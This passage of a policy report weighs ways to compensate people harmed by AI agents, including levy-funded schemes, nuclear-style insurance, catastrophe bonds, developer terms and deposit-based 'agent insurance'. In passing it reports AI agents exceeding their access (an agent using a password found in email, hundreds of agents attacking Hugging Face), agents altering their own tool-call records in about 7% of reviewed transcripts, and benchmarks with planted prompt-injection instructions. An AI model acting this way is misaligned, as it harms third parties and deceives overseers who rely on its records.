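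Limits on payments also reduce how much a developer saves by preventing harm. Suppose the fund capped payments to each victim, and a quarter of all losses fell above the cap. Even under a levy on harm caused, the check would save the careful developer only $6 million, because victims would bear the losses above the cap. A minimum loss has a similar effect for small losses. Haykel's minimum would keep down the cost of handling claims, but if it excluded the person who lost a place in a fitness class, a fault that did the same to a million people might never raise anybody's levy.

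A very large accident could empty the fund. A fund with $500 million, for example, could cover only 1% of the losses from a $50 billion accident. Erdélyi and Erdélyi thought this very unlikely to happen with AI and saw little need for extra charges after an accident or for public money, though they acknowledged that this could change. Their view is harder to accept now that hundreds of agents have attacked one company together.

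Governments arrange cover for nuclear accidents in layers. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes the Paris Convention, a treaty under which private insurance provides at least €700 million for an accident, the country where the plant stands at least €500 million, and the member countries together at least €300 million. Tran is wary of copying the public layers for AI. Private companies develop AI mainly for profit, whereas a public programme such as vaccination protects the whole population, so taxpayers might end up covering AI losses while investors kept the gains.

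The table shows a second drawback of public money. If the state paid half of every claim, the check would save the careful developer $4 million instead of $8 million. The developer would then lose money on a check that cost $5 million, even though it would prevent $8 million of harm. A government can largely avoid this by paying only above a high threshold, so developers still bear the full cost of ordinary accidents.

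### Should developers get protection from lawsuits in return?

Any of these funds could operate alongside ordinary lawsuits. But some proposals would protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for financing a fund, as the American vaccine scheme does for manufacturers. Haykel discusses immunity for developers that submit to outside audits and join a no-fault scheme.

Developers may seek protection from lawsuits without paying into a compensation fund. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would limit lawsuits over disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or destroy $1 billion of property. To qualify, a developer would have to publish safety reports and show that it had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Publishing these reports might help prevent a disaster, but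 it would not provide compensation for people hurt in one.

Supporters of the exchange argue that victims get paid sooner and developers know what they will owe. Erdélyi and Erdélyi add that courts may otherwise stretch the law unpredictably to help a sympathetic victim. The policy writer Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that innovative technologies have very often had limited liability. He cites Covid-19 vaccines, SpaceX launches, mobile phone towers, social media and, above all, software.

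These examples support immunity for AI developers less than they seem to. In an American rocket launch, the companies involved waive claims against each other, but people on the ground can still sue, and the launch company must carry insurance for their claims. That is nearly the opposite of making a developer immune from the flour mill's claims. Cars and prescription drugs also came into wide use without general immunity for their makers.

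Ball makes a stronger argument in another essay for Hyperdimensional. He writes that suing is so expensive that plaintiffs go after whoever has the most money, which will often be the developer of the underlying model, even if somebody else was more to blame. Suing the developer can help when the company at fault is bankrupt. But if the restaurant chain had carelessly given its agent too much freedom, making the developer pay would do little to make restaurant chains more careful. A fund with recourse would already have paid the mill, so it could pursue the chain.

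The main objection to immunity is that it gives the developer less reason to be careful. If the developer pays only a flat levy, adding the password check saves it $800,000, rather than the $8 million it would save if every victim sued and won. Defenders can fairly reply that victims rarely win today. If courts made the developer pay for only a tenth of the harm, the check would save it $800,000 under the present system too. Replacing lawsuits with the levy would then leave deterrence unchanged, and the mill would finally be paid.

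That reply assumes the law will stay as weak as it is now. The Future of Life Institute's model law would make developers liable for catastrophic harm regardless of fault, defect or whether they had followed industry practice. If a legislature gave developers immunity first, it would be much harder to pass such a law later. Developers would also be buying protection while their victims had little bargaining power.

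Critics also worry that replacing lawsuits with a fund would lose the information that lawsuits bring out. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the EU's new product liability law, requires a company to disclose relevant evidence once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. A fund that pays whenever an agent causes a listed loss does not need to find out why the loss happened. Erdélyi and Erdélyi accept that funds are usually less open than courts.

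A fund could still ask for the kind of information that lawsuits bring out. Erdélyi and Erdélyi describe law professor Tracy Pearl's plan for a fund to compensate people injured by self-driving cars. Manufacturers that joined would have to share data and take part in a programme to improve their designs. This could reveal more than litigation does, since many lawsuits end in private settlements, but it would depend on officials having the power and the motive to ask awkward questions. Recourse, the fund's right to recover its money from whoever was at fault, would give them a motive to find out who that was.

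Under the plans proposed by Pearl and by Erdélyi and Erdélyi, victims would give up the right to sue only if they accepted an award. This protects people with strong claims, though someone close to bankruptcy may feel unable to refuse. If accepting an award ends the claim, a careless developer owes nothing more, but if the claim passes to the fund, the fund can still collect from the developer and the victim is no worse off.

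European countries have less freedom to offer immunity because the new directive forbids them to limit what a company owes an injured person under it. A country could still restrict lawsuits over losses the directive doesn't cover, such as the mill's, but many victims have no good claim for those losses.

Complete immunity for developers therefore looks hard to justify. A fund can pay victims quickly whether or not it later bills the developer, so immunity is not needed for fast payment. Immunity does give developers certainty, but a high cap on what the fund can recover from them, with an exception for recklessness, would provide much of that certainty and still charge careless developers more for most accidents.

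### Developers a levy might miss

A fund also has to collect from companies that have no office in the country. The 2024 design would charge the distributor when a system's maker is outside the EU. The new directive similarly makes importers and foreign manufacturers' representatives liable for defective products. But a restaurant chain in Lyon might use an agent through a foreign website, with no importer or distributor in between. The fund could then charge the chain, although it may know little about the model's safety.

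A levy on revenue raises nothing from a model that its maker lets people download for free. The directive does not apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a business that builds a free model into a product and sells it can be liable for harm the product causes. Tran gives the example of a company in South-East Asia that builds a medical chatbot on one of Meta's Llama models. A patient who received dangerous advice could probably claim against the local company, but Meta's responsibility is unsettled.

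Erdélyi and Erdélyi would exempt users of AI from contributing, which makes sense if the fund aims to influence the companies that design AI. With a free model, though, the user may be the only person left to charge. A levy on computing power has an advantage here, despite its effect on the careful developer in the earlier example, because companies that rent out computing power could collect it from all their customers, whoever made the model. People who ran agents on their own machines would still avoid the levy.

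International cooperation could close some of these gaps, but Tran expects rivalry between the United States and China to make it difficult. Gaps can remain even among countries that want a treaty. Until the late 1980s, two nuclear liability treaties, the Paris Convention and the Vienna Convention, operated independently, so an accident in a country under one did not automatically create liability for damage in a country under the other. Funds for AI harms could leave the same gap if each country's fund covered only harm from its own developers.

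### Victims with nobody to claim from

An orphan claim is one where the victim can find nobody able to pay, because the responsible party is unknown or has no money. These victims have few other sources of compensation. AI companies were the main source in the incidents Xiao and colleagues studied, providing compensation in 53 of the 65 cases.

Compensation funds for car accidents offer a good model. EU countries must each have a body that compensates people hit by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. In Germany, motor insurers finance this body, and each insurer's share depends largely on the number and type of vehicles it covers. A fund for AI agents could work the same way, with developers contributing according to how many agents they run and what those agents can do.

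Some claims are only partly orphaned. Many American states limit what each defendant pays to its own share of the fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of mock jurors, gives the example of a defendant who is 20% at fault for a $100,000 loss. That defendant owes $20,000, even if the other defendant has no money to pay the remaining $80,000. If a court found the developer 30% at fault for the mill's $40,000 loss and the restaurant chain had gone bankrupt, the mill would receive $12,000. An orphan fund could add the missing $28,000. Such a fund is less necessary under the EU directive, which allows a victim to recover the whole loss from any one of the liable companies.

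Paying orphan claims from a shared levy rewards developers whose agents are hard to trace. If one of the ten developers caused $10 million of harm that nobody could link to it, it would pay $1 million through the levy and the other nine would together pay $9 million. The European Parliament's register of robots would have helped by giving each machine a number that connected it to a fund. An AI agent could present a similar identifier whenever it logged in to a system or placed an order. Someone could remove the identifier, but businesses such as the mill could refuse to deal with agents that had none.

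## Could AI developers be required to carry insurance?

A compensation fund for AI harms would need a new organisation to collect the levy and judge claims. Insurers already do this kind of work, so a government could instead require developers to buy liability insurance. Several proposals for AI borrow from the Price-Anderson Act, which since 1957 has required operators of US nuclear power plants to show that they can pay for accidents.

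### The nuclear model

Under the US Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant must carry the most liability insurance that private companies will sell it on reasonable terms, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the country's large reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. With 95 reactors, the plant's policy and the shared payments could together provide about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). The industry owes nothing beyond that. Congress would decide whether to pay the remaining victims, and the act provides no source of money for this.

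Reactor owners commit to funding the shared layer but pay into it only after an accident. Their payments are capped at $24.7 million per reactor a year, so collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years.

In return for the cap, a plant's owner accepts all liability to the public, even if a supplier made the mistake, and gives up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Ordinary American insurance policies exclude nuclear accidents, but the plant's own policy covers the victims.

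The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the average premium for a site with one reactor at about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the cover it buys. No accident has yet led to claims large enough to draw on the shared layer of cover. The largest claims followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which cost insurers about $71 million. The insurers gave evacuated families money for living expenses and later settled a class action over economic losses like the flour mill's.

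The costs of a much worse accident could exceed the cap. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

In the 1950s, insurers had no record of reactor accidents on which to base premiums. They formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, and offered $60 million of cover when no other American industry had been able to buy more than $15 million. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021) explains that the pool still relies on its underwriters' judgment. It treats the whole industry as one risk over many years, so premiums collected both before and after a loss help cover it.

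The pool originally offered $60 million of cover for each plant, worth $546 million in 2019 prices. In 2019 it offered $450 million, so cover had fallen in real terms despite six decades of mostly good experience. This is a reason to be cautious about forecasts that AI cover will grow quickly once insurers know the risks better.

### Why nuclear operators inspect each other

The nuclear companies are also both customers and owners of a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL). NEIL alone provides the $1.06 billion of cover that each site must have for cleaning up the plant itself, and in 2019 it carried 27% of the liability pool's exposure. After heavy losses it can charge its members up to ten times their annual premium, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024), though it has never done so. Each member therefore has a financial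 reason to care how the others run their plants.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) points out that NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Utilities founded INPO after Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants. It collects operating data continuously, and the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026) describes a platform on which a company can compare its reactors with the rest of the industry. When one utility ignored INPO's warnings, INPO sent them to the company's board and to the NRC, and two of the utility's top executives lost their jobs.

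Ho Nieh, chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), says in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) that inspections by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Insurers consult INPO's standards when they decide whether to cover a reactor and what to charge. Research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1998 linked INPO's work to fewer unexpected shutdowns, which saves operators money.

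The nuclear plants' shared reputation probably did more to bring about INPO than their shared insurance bill under Price-Anderson. Camacho reports that the utilities founded INPO on the premise that one accident could ruin them all. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, credits Price-Anderson instead, arguing that Three Mile Island made the plants' owners realise they were each other's insurers. That may have helped, but in 1979 the shared layer could cost an owner only $5 million per reactor, a small sum for a utility. The owners had more to fear from the public and the regulator turning against nuclear power as a whole.

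Start-ups with new reactor designs have been slower to join INPO. In April 2026 only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme belonged to its scheme for suppliers. In July TerraPower became the first advanced reactor company to gain membership (Nuclear News, *TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, 2026). AI developers are more like these start-ups than the established utilities, so they might not form a strict inspection body unless a law pushes them to.

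### Liability with and without insurance

Trout would apply the nuclear rules to developers of the most advanced AI models. His scheme covers "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. The developer's liability would have three features:

- It would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. The developer could still argue that a victim had wrongfully caused the damage or failed to limit it.
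- It would be exclusive, so the developer would be the only company that owed victims anything.
- It would be limited by a cap well above what the developer could pay from its own assets, and the developer would have to insure against it.

Exclusive liability makes insurance easier to supply. If victims could sue the developer and thousands of deployers over one accident, an insurer might have to pay under many policies at once. But exclusive liability also protects careless deployers. A bank that let an agent move money without any checks would owe nothing to outsiders after a catastrophe. Trout expects deployers to have less influence over accidents as models become more autonomous, which would weaken this objection but not remove it.

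Combining a liability cap with compulsory insurance would weaken the incentive to prevent accidents for developers that could pay more than the cap and strengthen it for poorer ones. In the earlier example, a developer could spend $100 million a year to halve its 2% chance of causing a $50 billion accident. If it could pay for the whole accident, this safety work would save it $500 million a year on average. A cap at the nuclear level of $16.3 billion would cut that saving to $163 million, so the developer would still do the work but would reject an equally effective measure that cost $200 million. A developer with only $2 billion in assets and no insurance would save just $20 million by doing the same work. Compulsory insurance up to the cap, with a fully risk-based premium, would raise its saving to $163 million.

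Trout replies that the cap could be much higher. He suggests that raising it far above about $200 billion would reduce AI companies' activity without making them more careful. No insurer could provide cover on that scale today.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, a model state bill from July 2026, also imposes strict liability but doesn't cap it or require insurance. It applies to harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures at least 500, significantly disrupts critical infrastructure or destroys more than $1 billion of property. For deaths, injuries and property, it adds up harm over 12 months, so many small accidents could together reach a threshold. It would not cover the flour mill's loss, and probably not the Hugging Face break-in.

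Unlimited liability has little effect on a developer that cannot pay. The bill partly addresses this by making all the developers behind a model jointly liable. If a start-up adapted a large company's model and caused a disaster, victims could claim full damages from the large company, which could then seek a share from the start-up. A developer that released its model for others to download would remain liable for five years for foreseeable catastrophes. The bill also voids contracts that would make customers pay the developer's share.

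A legislature could combine the two approaches by adopting the bill's liability rule and adding a duty to insure.

### What developers can buy today

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Greg Allen discusses this figure in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The cover would pay for at most 0.6% of the damage from a $50 billion accident. Companies in better-understood industries can buy billions of dollars of cover.

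Specialist insurers sell AI policies with limits of $25 million to $50 million per customer. Those limits would be ample for the restaurant chain if the policies covered its purchasing agent. But some AI policies protect only the company that buys them. Munich Re, for instance, pays when a model's accuracy falls below an agreed level, which would not help the mill.

Most business insurance policies do not mention AI, so they might cover an agent's mistakes even though the premium does not account for them. Insurers call this silent cover, and many now want to remove it. More than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions with state regulators in 2026, and in April The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

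Some exclusions are very broad. W.R. Berkley, a large insurer, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer might lose its cover merely because a plaintiff alleged that an agent was involved. Other insurers may never apply their exclusions. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to use its own. In July Verisk, whose subsidiary drafts standard policy wording, confirmed it was working on exclusions specifically for AI agents.

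If the restaurant chain's insurer adopted such an exclusion, the mill could win its case but be able to collect only from the chain's own assets. The nuclear exclusion does not have this effect because the law requires someone else to provide the missing cover.

The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI in 2025 against nine criteria that insurers have used since the 1980s to judge whether they can insure a risk. Generative AI failed three outright and raised difficulties on five more. Two of the failures were that the largest possible loss is too great and that insurers cannot see how their customers use AI. CSIS describes the third as the average size of a loss in one passage and the frequency of losses in another, and insurers lack good data on both. Payments over false or misleading AI output alone have ranged from about C$812 for Air Canada's chatbot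 to $25 million for an engineering firm deceived by a faked video of its executives.

The association also checked 14 kinds of AI risk against eight common types of business insurance and found cover excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations. That count overstates the gap in cover, because it includes combinations where nobody would expect cover, such as a patent dispute under an employment policy, and a company needs only one policy that covers a given risk. Injury and physical property damage caused by faulty AI generally remain insurable.

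Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". Existing policies pay some claims, and they expect a dedicated market to develop, as one did for cyber insurance. Several insurers have begun selling AI cover without government help.

Their argument is persuasive for losses like the mill's, which are small enough for an ordinary policy and may become frequent enough for insurers to price. It is weaker for a $50 billion accident. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to become a mainstream product, and it could grow without insurers being able to absorb a single loss that large.

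### Where more money could come from

Many of the people with detailed plans for AI insurance also sell it. Trout wrote his 2024 paper as an independent researcher but now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI agents and has its own safety standard for them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, and Anthropic and OpenAI, which might buy the cover. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes licensed private auditors for AI, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends using them. These people know the market well, but they have an interest in its growth. Trout and colleagues think that policies with limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate on shared data and standards, and their interest is a reason to treat that date with some caution.

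*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, by Trout and two colleagues at AIUC, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani (2026), proposes a mutual insurer for the leading developers. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. They argue that lawsuits do these jobs badly because most end in settlements between lawyers, without an expert investigation of what went wrong.

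Suppose five developers own such a mutual and share its losses equally, and it covers the first $20 billion of any member's accident. If one member did the $100 million of safety work, the mutual's expected payments would fall by $200 million a year. That member's share of the saving would be only $40 million, so it would have little reason to do the work voluntarily. The other four would save the remaining $160 million, so they would have good reason to make the work a condition of membership.

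Rivalry would make mutual insurance harder for AI developers than it is for nuclear plants. Utilities often serve separate regions, while AI developers compete for the same customers and would be reluctant to show each other their failures. A mutual controlled by large companies might also set standards that kept new competitors out. And a serious AI accident could hurt every member's finances just when the mutual needed their money.

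Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. Reti and Weil's *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) describes how they would work. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the AI developer pays the investors a yearly return. If a defined disaster occurs, the investors lose their money, which goes towards the losses. Insurers already use such bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

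Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would demand an additional four to six times that amount for taking the risk, so the developer would pay 10–14% of the cover each year. Five developers each paying $10 million a year could support a total of $350 million to $500 million of cover, and the market might later grow to $3 billion to $5 billion.

An independent index of each developer's safety would set part of the price. If the safety work halved the risk and the index reflected this, a developer's yearly payment on $100 million of cover would fall from $10–14 million to $5–7 million. This is a surprisingly strong incentive, since the work would reduce the bond's average losses by only $1 million a year. A developer would still need $1.4–2 billion of cover for the saving to match the $100 million cost of the work, which is more cover than it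 would have with an equal share of the larger market.

The bonds also need a clear rule for when investors lose their money. A court judgment would be accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an agent gaining control of a set amount of computing power, would allow faster payment but might not match the harm. Investors may also dislike a bond that loses money at the same time as their technology shares, although Reti and Weil suggest that some could protect themselves by betting against those shares.

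Both CSIS and Trout and colleagues would rely on the government to cover the largest losses. In the plan CSIS describes, private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry-financed pool would pay the next tens of billions, and a government backstop would cover losses beyond that.

| Source of money | Amount | Share of a $50 billion accident |
|---|---|---|
| Largest specialist AI policy | $50 million | 0.1% |
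| OpenAI's reported cover | $300 million | 0.6% |
| First catastrophe bonds, for five developers together | $350–500 million | 0.7–1% |
| Catastrophe bonds if the market grows | $3–5 billion | 6–10% |
| Nuclear plants' two private layers, for comparison | $16.3 billion | 33% |
| Proposed AI industry pool | Low tens of billions | Perhaps half |

A backstop needs a precise definition of the disasters it covers. The drug company Merck and its insurers spent years disputing whether a 2017 cyberattack fell under an exclusion for acts of war. About $1.4 billion was at stake, and they settled only in 2024. Tran expects similar disputes over what counts as an "AI incident".

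A free government backstop is a subsidy even in years without an accident, although CSIS argues that it would cost nothing if no disaster ever triggered it. Suppose developers paid fully risk-based charges for the first $25 billion of the accident and the government covered the other $25 billion without charge. With a 2% chance of an accident, the backstop would be worth $500 million a year. It would also halve what the developer saved by doing the safety work, to $250 million, as happens when the state pays half of a fund's claims. Critics of Price-Anderson make the same complaint about nuclear power. A government could reduce the subsidy by charging for its layer and lowering the fee for safer developers.

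### Would insurers make agents safer?

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout finds that insurance can do little to reduce harm where losses are small or fall on a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere, but much more where catastrophes hit outsiders. Besides the judgment-proof problem and the race between developers, he notes that each developer gains only part of the benefit of its safety research, because its rivals can use the results. An insurer that covered all of them could pay for that research and require every developer to apply it.

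Trout warns against a broad mandate with low coverage limits that lets developers insure however they like. A developer could satisfy it through a captive, an insurance company that it owns. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives. Unless the captive passes the risk on, no outsider has money at stake or a reason to inspect the developer. Trout would instead require a few major developers to buy high-limit cover for catastrophic risks only, preferably from a single specialised mutual insurer.

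Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also wants compulsory insurance but relies on competition between insurers, who lose money on claims if they charge too little and lose customers if they charge too much. He prefers this to the licensed auditors proposed in recent American bills, whom developers would typically choose and pay. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that auditors would be more independent if they needed a public licence and couldn't own shares in the companies they check. That would help, but a strict auditor could still lose customers.

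Competition among insurers works best when their mistakes show up quickly. An insurer that ignored a 2% yearly risk would have about an 82% chance of going ten years without a claim, and could take customers from more careful rivals during that time. Trout's single insurer therefore seems the better choice for rare disasters. It could overcharge, but regulation of its premiums or ownership by its customers would limit this. Weil accepts that premiums will not reflect the most extreme risks, because an insurer that could not pay for a catastrophe has no more reason than an auditor to worry about the catastrophe's full cost. He would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments, and would keep those risks under public oversight.

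Correlated losses are a problem even when each one is small. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80% of AI deployments depend on three companies' models. If a fault in one model led 10,000 purchasing agents to cause $40,000 of damage each, the total would be $400 million, more than OpenAI's reported cover. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to consider excluding losses caused by failures at the developers of underlying models, at least for now. With that exclusion, the restaurant chain's policy might pay if the chain had used its agent carelessly but not if the model was faulty, in which case the mill would need the developer to have its own cover.

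Because there are only a handful of developers to cover, insurers would have to rely more on inspections than on past claims, as nuclear insurers do. But some of the most capable models are available only to selected users, so insurers do not always have the access they need. CSIS cites an analysis by the broker Gallagher Re, which found that insurers therefore have to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

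According to Trout and colleagues, the length of tasks that agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months, so records of past losses soon become outdated. They propose using tests of an agent's current behaviour in place of some of this data. Weil proposes year-long policies that cover a developer whatever models it runs, with a new assessment after a major training run or a decision to let others download a model. This answers the objection that insurers could not write a new policy for every update, but they would still have to find new faults before those faults caused harm.

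A government could start with the nuclear rule and require developers to buy as much cover as insurers will sell. It would have to remove the option to self-insure, which Price-Anderson also allows, according to the text on OpenJurist. The amount of cover available would be small at first. With $300 million of cover, halving a 2% annual risk of a full payout would reduce a fully risk-based premium by only $3 million a year, far too little to pay for $100 million of safety work. An insurer could have more influence by making the safety work a condition of cover. But because cover would be mandatory, the insurer could then stop a company from operating by refusing it, so developers would need a way to appeal to a regulator.

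## Could developers pay for repairs directly?

A developer can also commit its own money to compensating victims, without relying on an insurer or an industry fund. The largest developers could afford to pay a lot. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion settlement from its own balance sheet, five times OpenAI's reported insurance cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic paid because it was sued by authors whose books it had copied. Neither company's standard terms promise anything similar to people its agents harm.

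### What OpenAI and Anthropic promise now

OpenAI and Anthropic both make the user responsible for what an agent does. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, extend this to any purchases and require users to take up payment errors with their bank or payment provider. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for "all Actions" and warn that these may not "operate as you intended".

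Business customers get slightly more protection. OpenAI caps its liability to them at twelve months' fees unless it was grossly negligent or acted wilfully. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* set the same cap without that exception and exclude liability for lost data and lost profits. If an agent deleted a customer's database, the customer probably could not claim the data's value, even if it was below the cap. For services still in testing, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the limit to $1,000 or less, and OpenAI accepts no liability.

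| Who was harmed? | The most the developer's terms allow | Who decides a dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI business customer | Twelve months' fees, with exceptions | An arbitrator |
| Anthropic business customer | Twelve months' fees, but nothing for lost data or profits | An arbitrator |
| Anthropic consumer | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is higher | A court |
| Third party, such as the flour mill | No promise, but no cap either | A court |

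The restaurant chain could still have to cover the mill's claim under OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, as it could under the 2023 terms. Anthropic asks its business customers to cover only claims about data they supplied or about uses that break its rules. The agent found the mill's password in the chain's email, so Anthropic might argue that this narrower clause also applies.

### A deposit that pays automatically

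Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026), in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance*, propose a stronger kind of promise. Despite the name, no insurer is involved. The provider, meaning the company that builds and runs the agent, puts down its own money in advance, and a program decides most of the claim. The scheme works as follows:

1. The provider writes a rule that a program can check, such as "the agent emails only people on this list". It sets a fixed payout for breaking the rule and places a deposit in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that releases money only under preset conditions. It also posts a digital fingerprint of the rule there, so that it cannot quietly change the rule later.
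2. While the agent works, software records every action it takes through its tools. After each action, the software signs a fingerprint of the whole record so far and sends it to the user. It also signs a notice before each action, so the provider cannot let the agent act and then leave the action out. By default, a fingerprint also goes onto the blockchain every ten records or 30 seconds.
3. A user who thinks the agent broke a rule files a claim and puts down a deposit of their own, which discourages baseless claims. The smart contract sets the payout aside.
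4. The provider has three days to send the full record to an independent verifier. If it sends nothing, or if the record doesn't match the fingerprints, the user wins.
5. Otherwise, the verifier runs the rule on the record. If the agent broke the rule, the user receives the payout and gets the deposit back. If not, the provider keeps the user's deposit.

The three-day limit is the best part of the design. Victims usually have to get their evidence from the company they are claiming against, but under this design the company loses the claim if it withholds the record. The fingerprints also guard against tampering by the agents. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in which agents had altered the results of their own tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts reviewed.

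Hua and colleagues tested the rules on recorded sessions from three standard sets of agent tests. The program caught at least one violation in 451 (63.6%) of the 709 sessions that contained one. It raised false alarms in 20 of the 298 sessions without violations.

The results varied widely between the sets. In one, attackers plant malicious instructions for the agent to find, and the program caught 93% of successful attacks. That figure probably overstates real-world performance, because one rule banned a particular phishing link that a real provider would not know about in advance. In simulated airline and retail customer service, the program caught only 18% of the sessions with violations. The agents asked for customers' consent in ordinary conversation, which the program could not interpret. When the researchers gave the agents a tool that recorded consent explicitly, the customer service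 rate rose to 60% and the overall rate rose to 79.8%.

With better records, the provider also pays more often. In the earlier example, a $3 million check on passwords prevented $8 million of harm a year. Suppose every user claimed and the payouts matched their losses. If the program caught 18% of violations, the check would save the provider about $1.4 million, which is less than it costs, so the provider would not add it. If the program caught 60%, the check would save $4.8 million, which is more than it costs. But a provider with poor records would owe less in total, so it might prefer to keep them poor. Hua and colleagues hope businesses will demand these guarantees before they buy an agent, and those buyers could insist on good records too.

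As it stands, the scheme would not pay the flour mill, because only the session's registered user can claim. The restaurant chain could collect a payout for the mill's loss. A provider could register the mill instead, and the mill could refuse orders from agents whose providers had not done so. Even then, a $500 payout would leave the mill $39,500 short.

The deposit can also run out. The smart contract pays claims in the order users file them, and later claimants must wait for more money. A dishonest provider could make its own agent break a rule, then claim under another name and empty the deposit before real victims filed. Hua and colleagues point out that everyone would see the empty deposit, so the provider could do this only once before losing its reputation, but that would not pay the users who were waiting.

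### Restoring first and paying for the rest

A second design from 2026, proposed in *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026), would let an agent take certain risky actions only if its operator had registered a way to undo the damage, a formula for valuing any remaining damage and a bond to pay for it. In the paper's example, if an agent deleted too many rows from a database, the system would first restore a backup, then pay up to $1,000 for the rows still missing and the downtime. The $10,000 bond would cover ten claims of that size.

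In a simulated database test, recovery without a bond left 5,000 units of harm, each equal to one deleted row, while the full system left 2,470. Slightly more than half of the reduction came from allowing fewer harmful actions, and the rest came from payments. An ordinary account held by a trusted company produced the same result as the blockchain, so the blockchain matters only when the parties cannot agree on whom to trust.

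The design would cover a deleted customer list but not a stolen one. It excludes data leaks, irreversible transfers of money and damage to reputation, because nobody can undo these harms or reliably measure the losses in advance.

### Trusts, bonds and captives

Older ways of setting money aside don't need software to judge claims. A developer could put money in a trust for an independent trustee to hold for victims, as BP did after the Deepwater Horizon spill. It could post a bond before releasing an agent, either in cash or through a surety, a company that promises to pay if the developer doesn't. It could also pay yearly premiums to a captive, an insurance company it owns.

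| | Whose money pays? | What if the developer goes bankrupt? | Does an outsider have a reason to check its safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | The developer's | The trustee keeps the money for victims, unless a court reverses a recent transfer | No |
| Surety bond | The surety's, which then bills the developer | The surety still pays | Partly, though it may check finances more closely |
| Captive | The developer's, plus any cover the captive buys | The captive pays from its own reserves | Only if the captive passes some risk to another insurer |

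A trust protects money for victims but doesn't increase the developer's total assets. The developer with $2 billion in assets and a 2% yearly chance of a $50 billion accident would lose everything in the accident whether or not $500 million of its money were in a trust, so the trust would not change its incentive to do the safety work. Victims would still benefit, because the developer could not spend that $500 million on computer chips or pledge it to a bank.

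A surety bond can add outside money, and the developer still has a reason to be careful because the surety bills it afterwards. But a surety would probably ask a young company for collateral worth most of the bond.

A captive is the easiest of the three to misuse, because the parent company can underfund it or borrow its reserves back. A regulator could forbid such loans, let victims claim directly from the captive and require it to buy part of its cover from an outside insurer.

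### When a mine's bond is too small

A 1977 law requires American coal companies to post clean-up bonds. Before a company digs, the regulator estimates what it would cost to hire someone else to restore the land and requires a bond for that amount. The company can get up to 60% back once it has refilled and reshaped the land. It gets the last of the money only after plants have grown back and at least five more years have passed, or ten in dry regions. If the company abandons the mine, the regulator keeps the bond and uses it to restore the land.

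Suppose the bond is $10 million and the company could restore the land itself for $8 million. The company saves $2 million by doing the work instead of forfeiting the bond. But if the true cost is $50 million, the company saves $40 million by forfeiting the bond, and the public has to pay that $40 million.

Something similar happened at the Summitville gold mine in Colorado, which the state regulated. Its operator went bankrupt in 1992 and left acidic, metal-laden water draining towards a river. The state held a bond of only a few million dollars, but the clean-up has cost well over $150 million.

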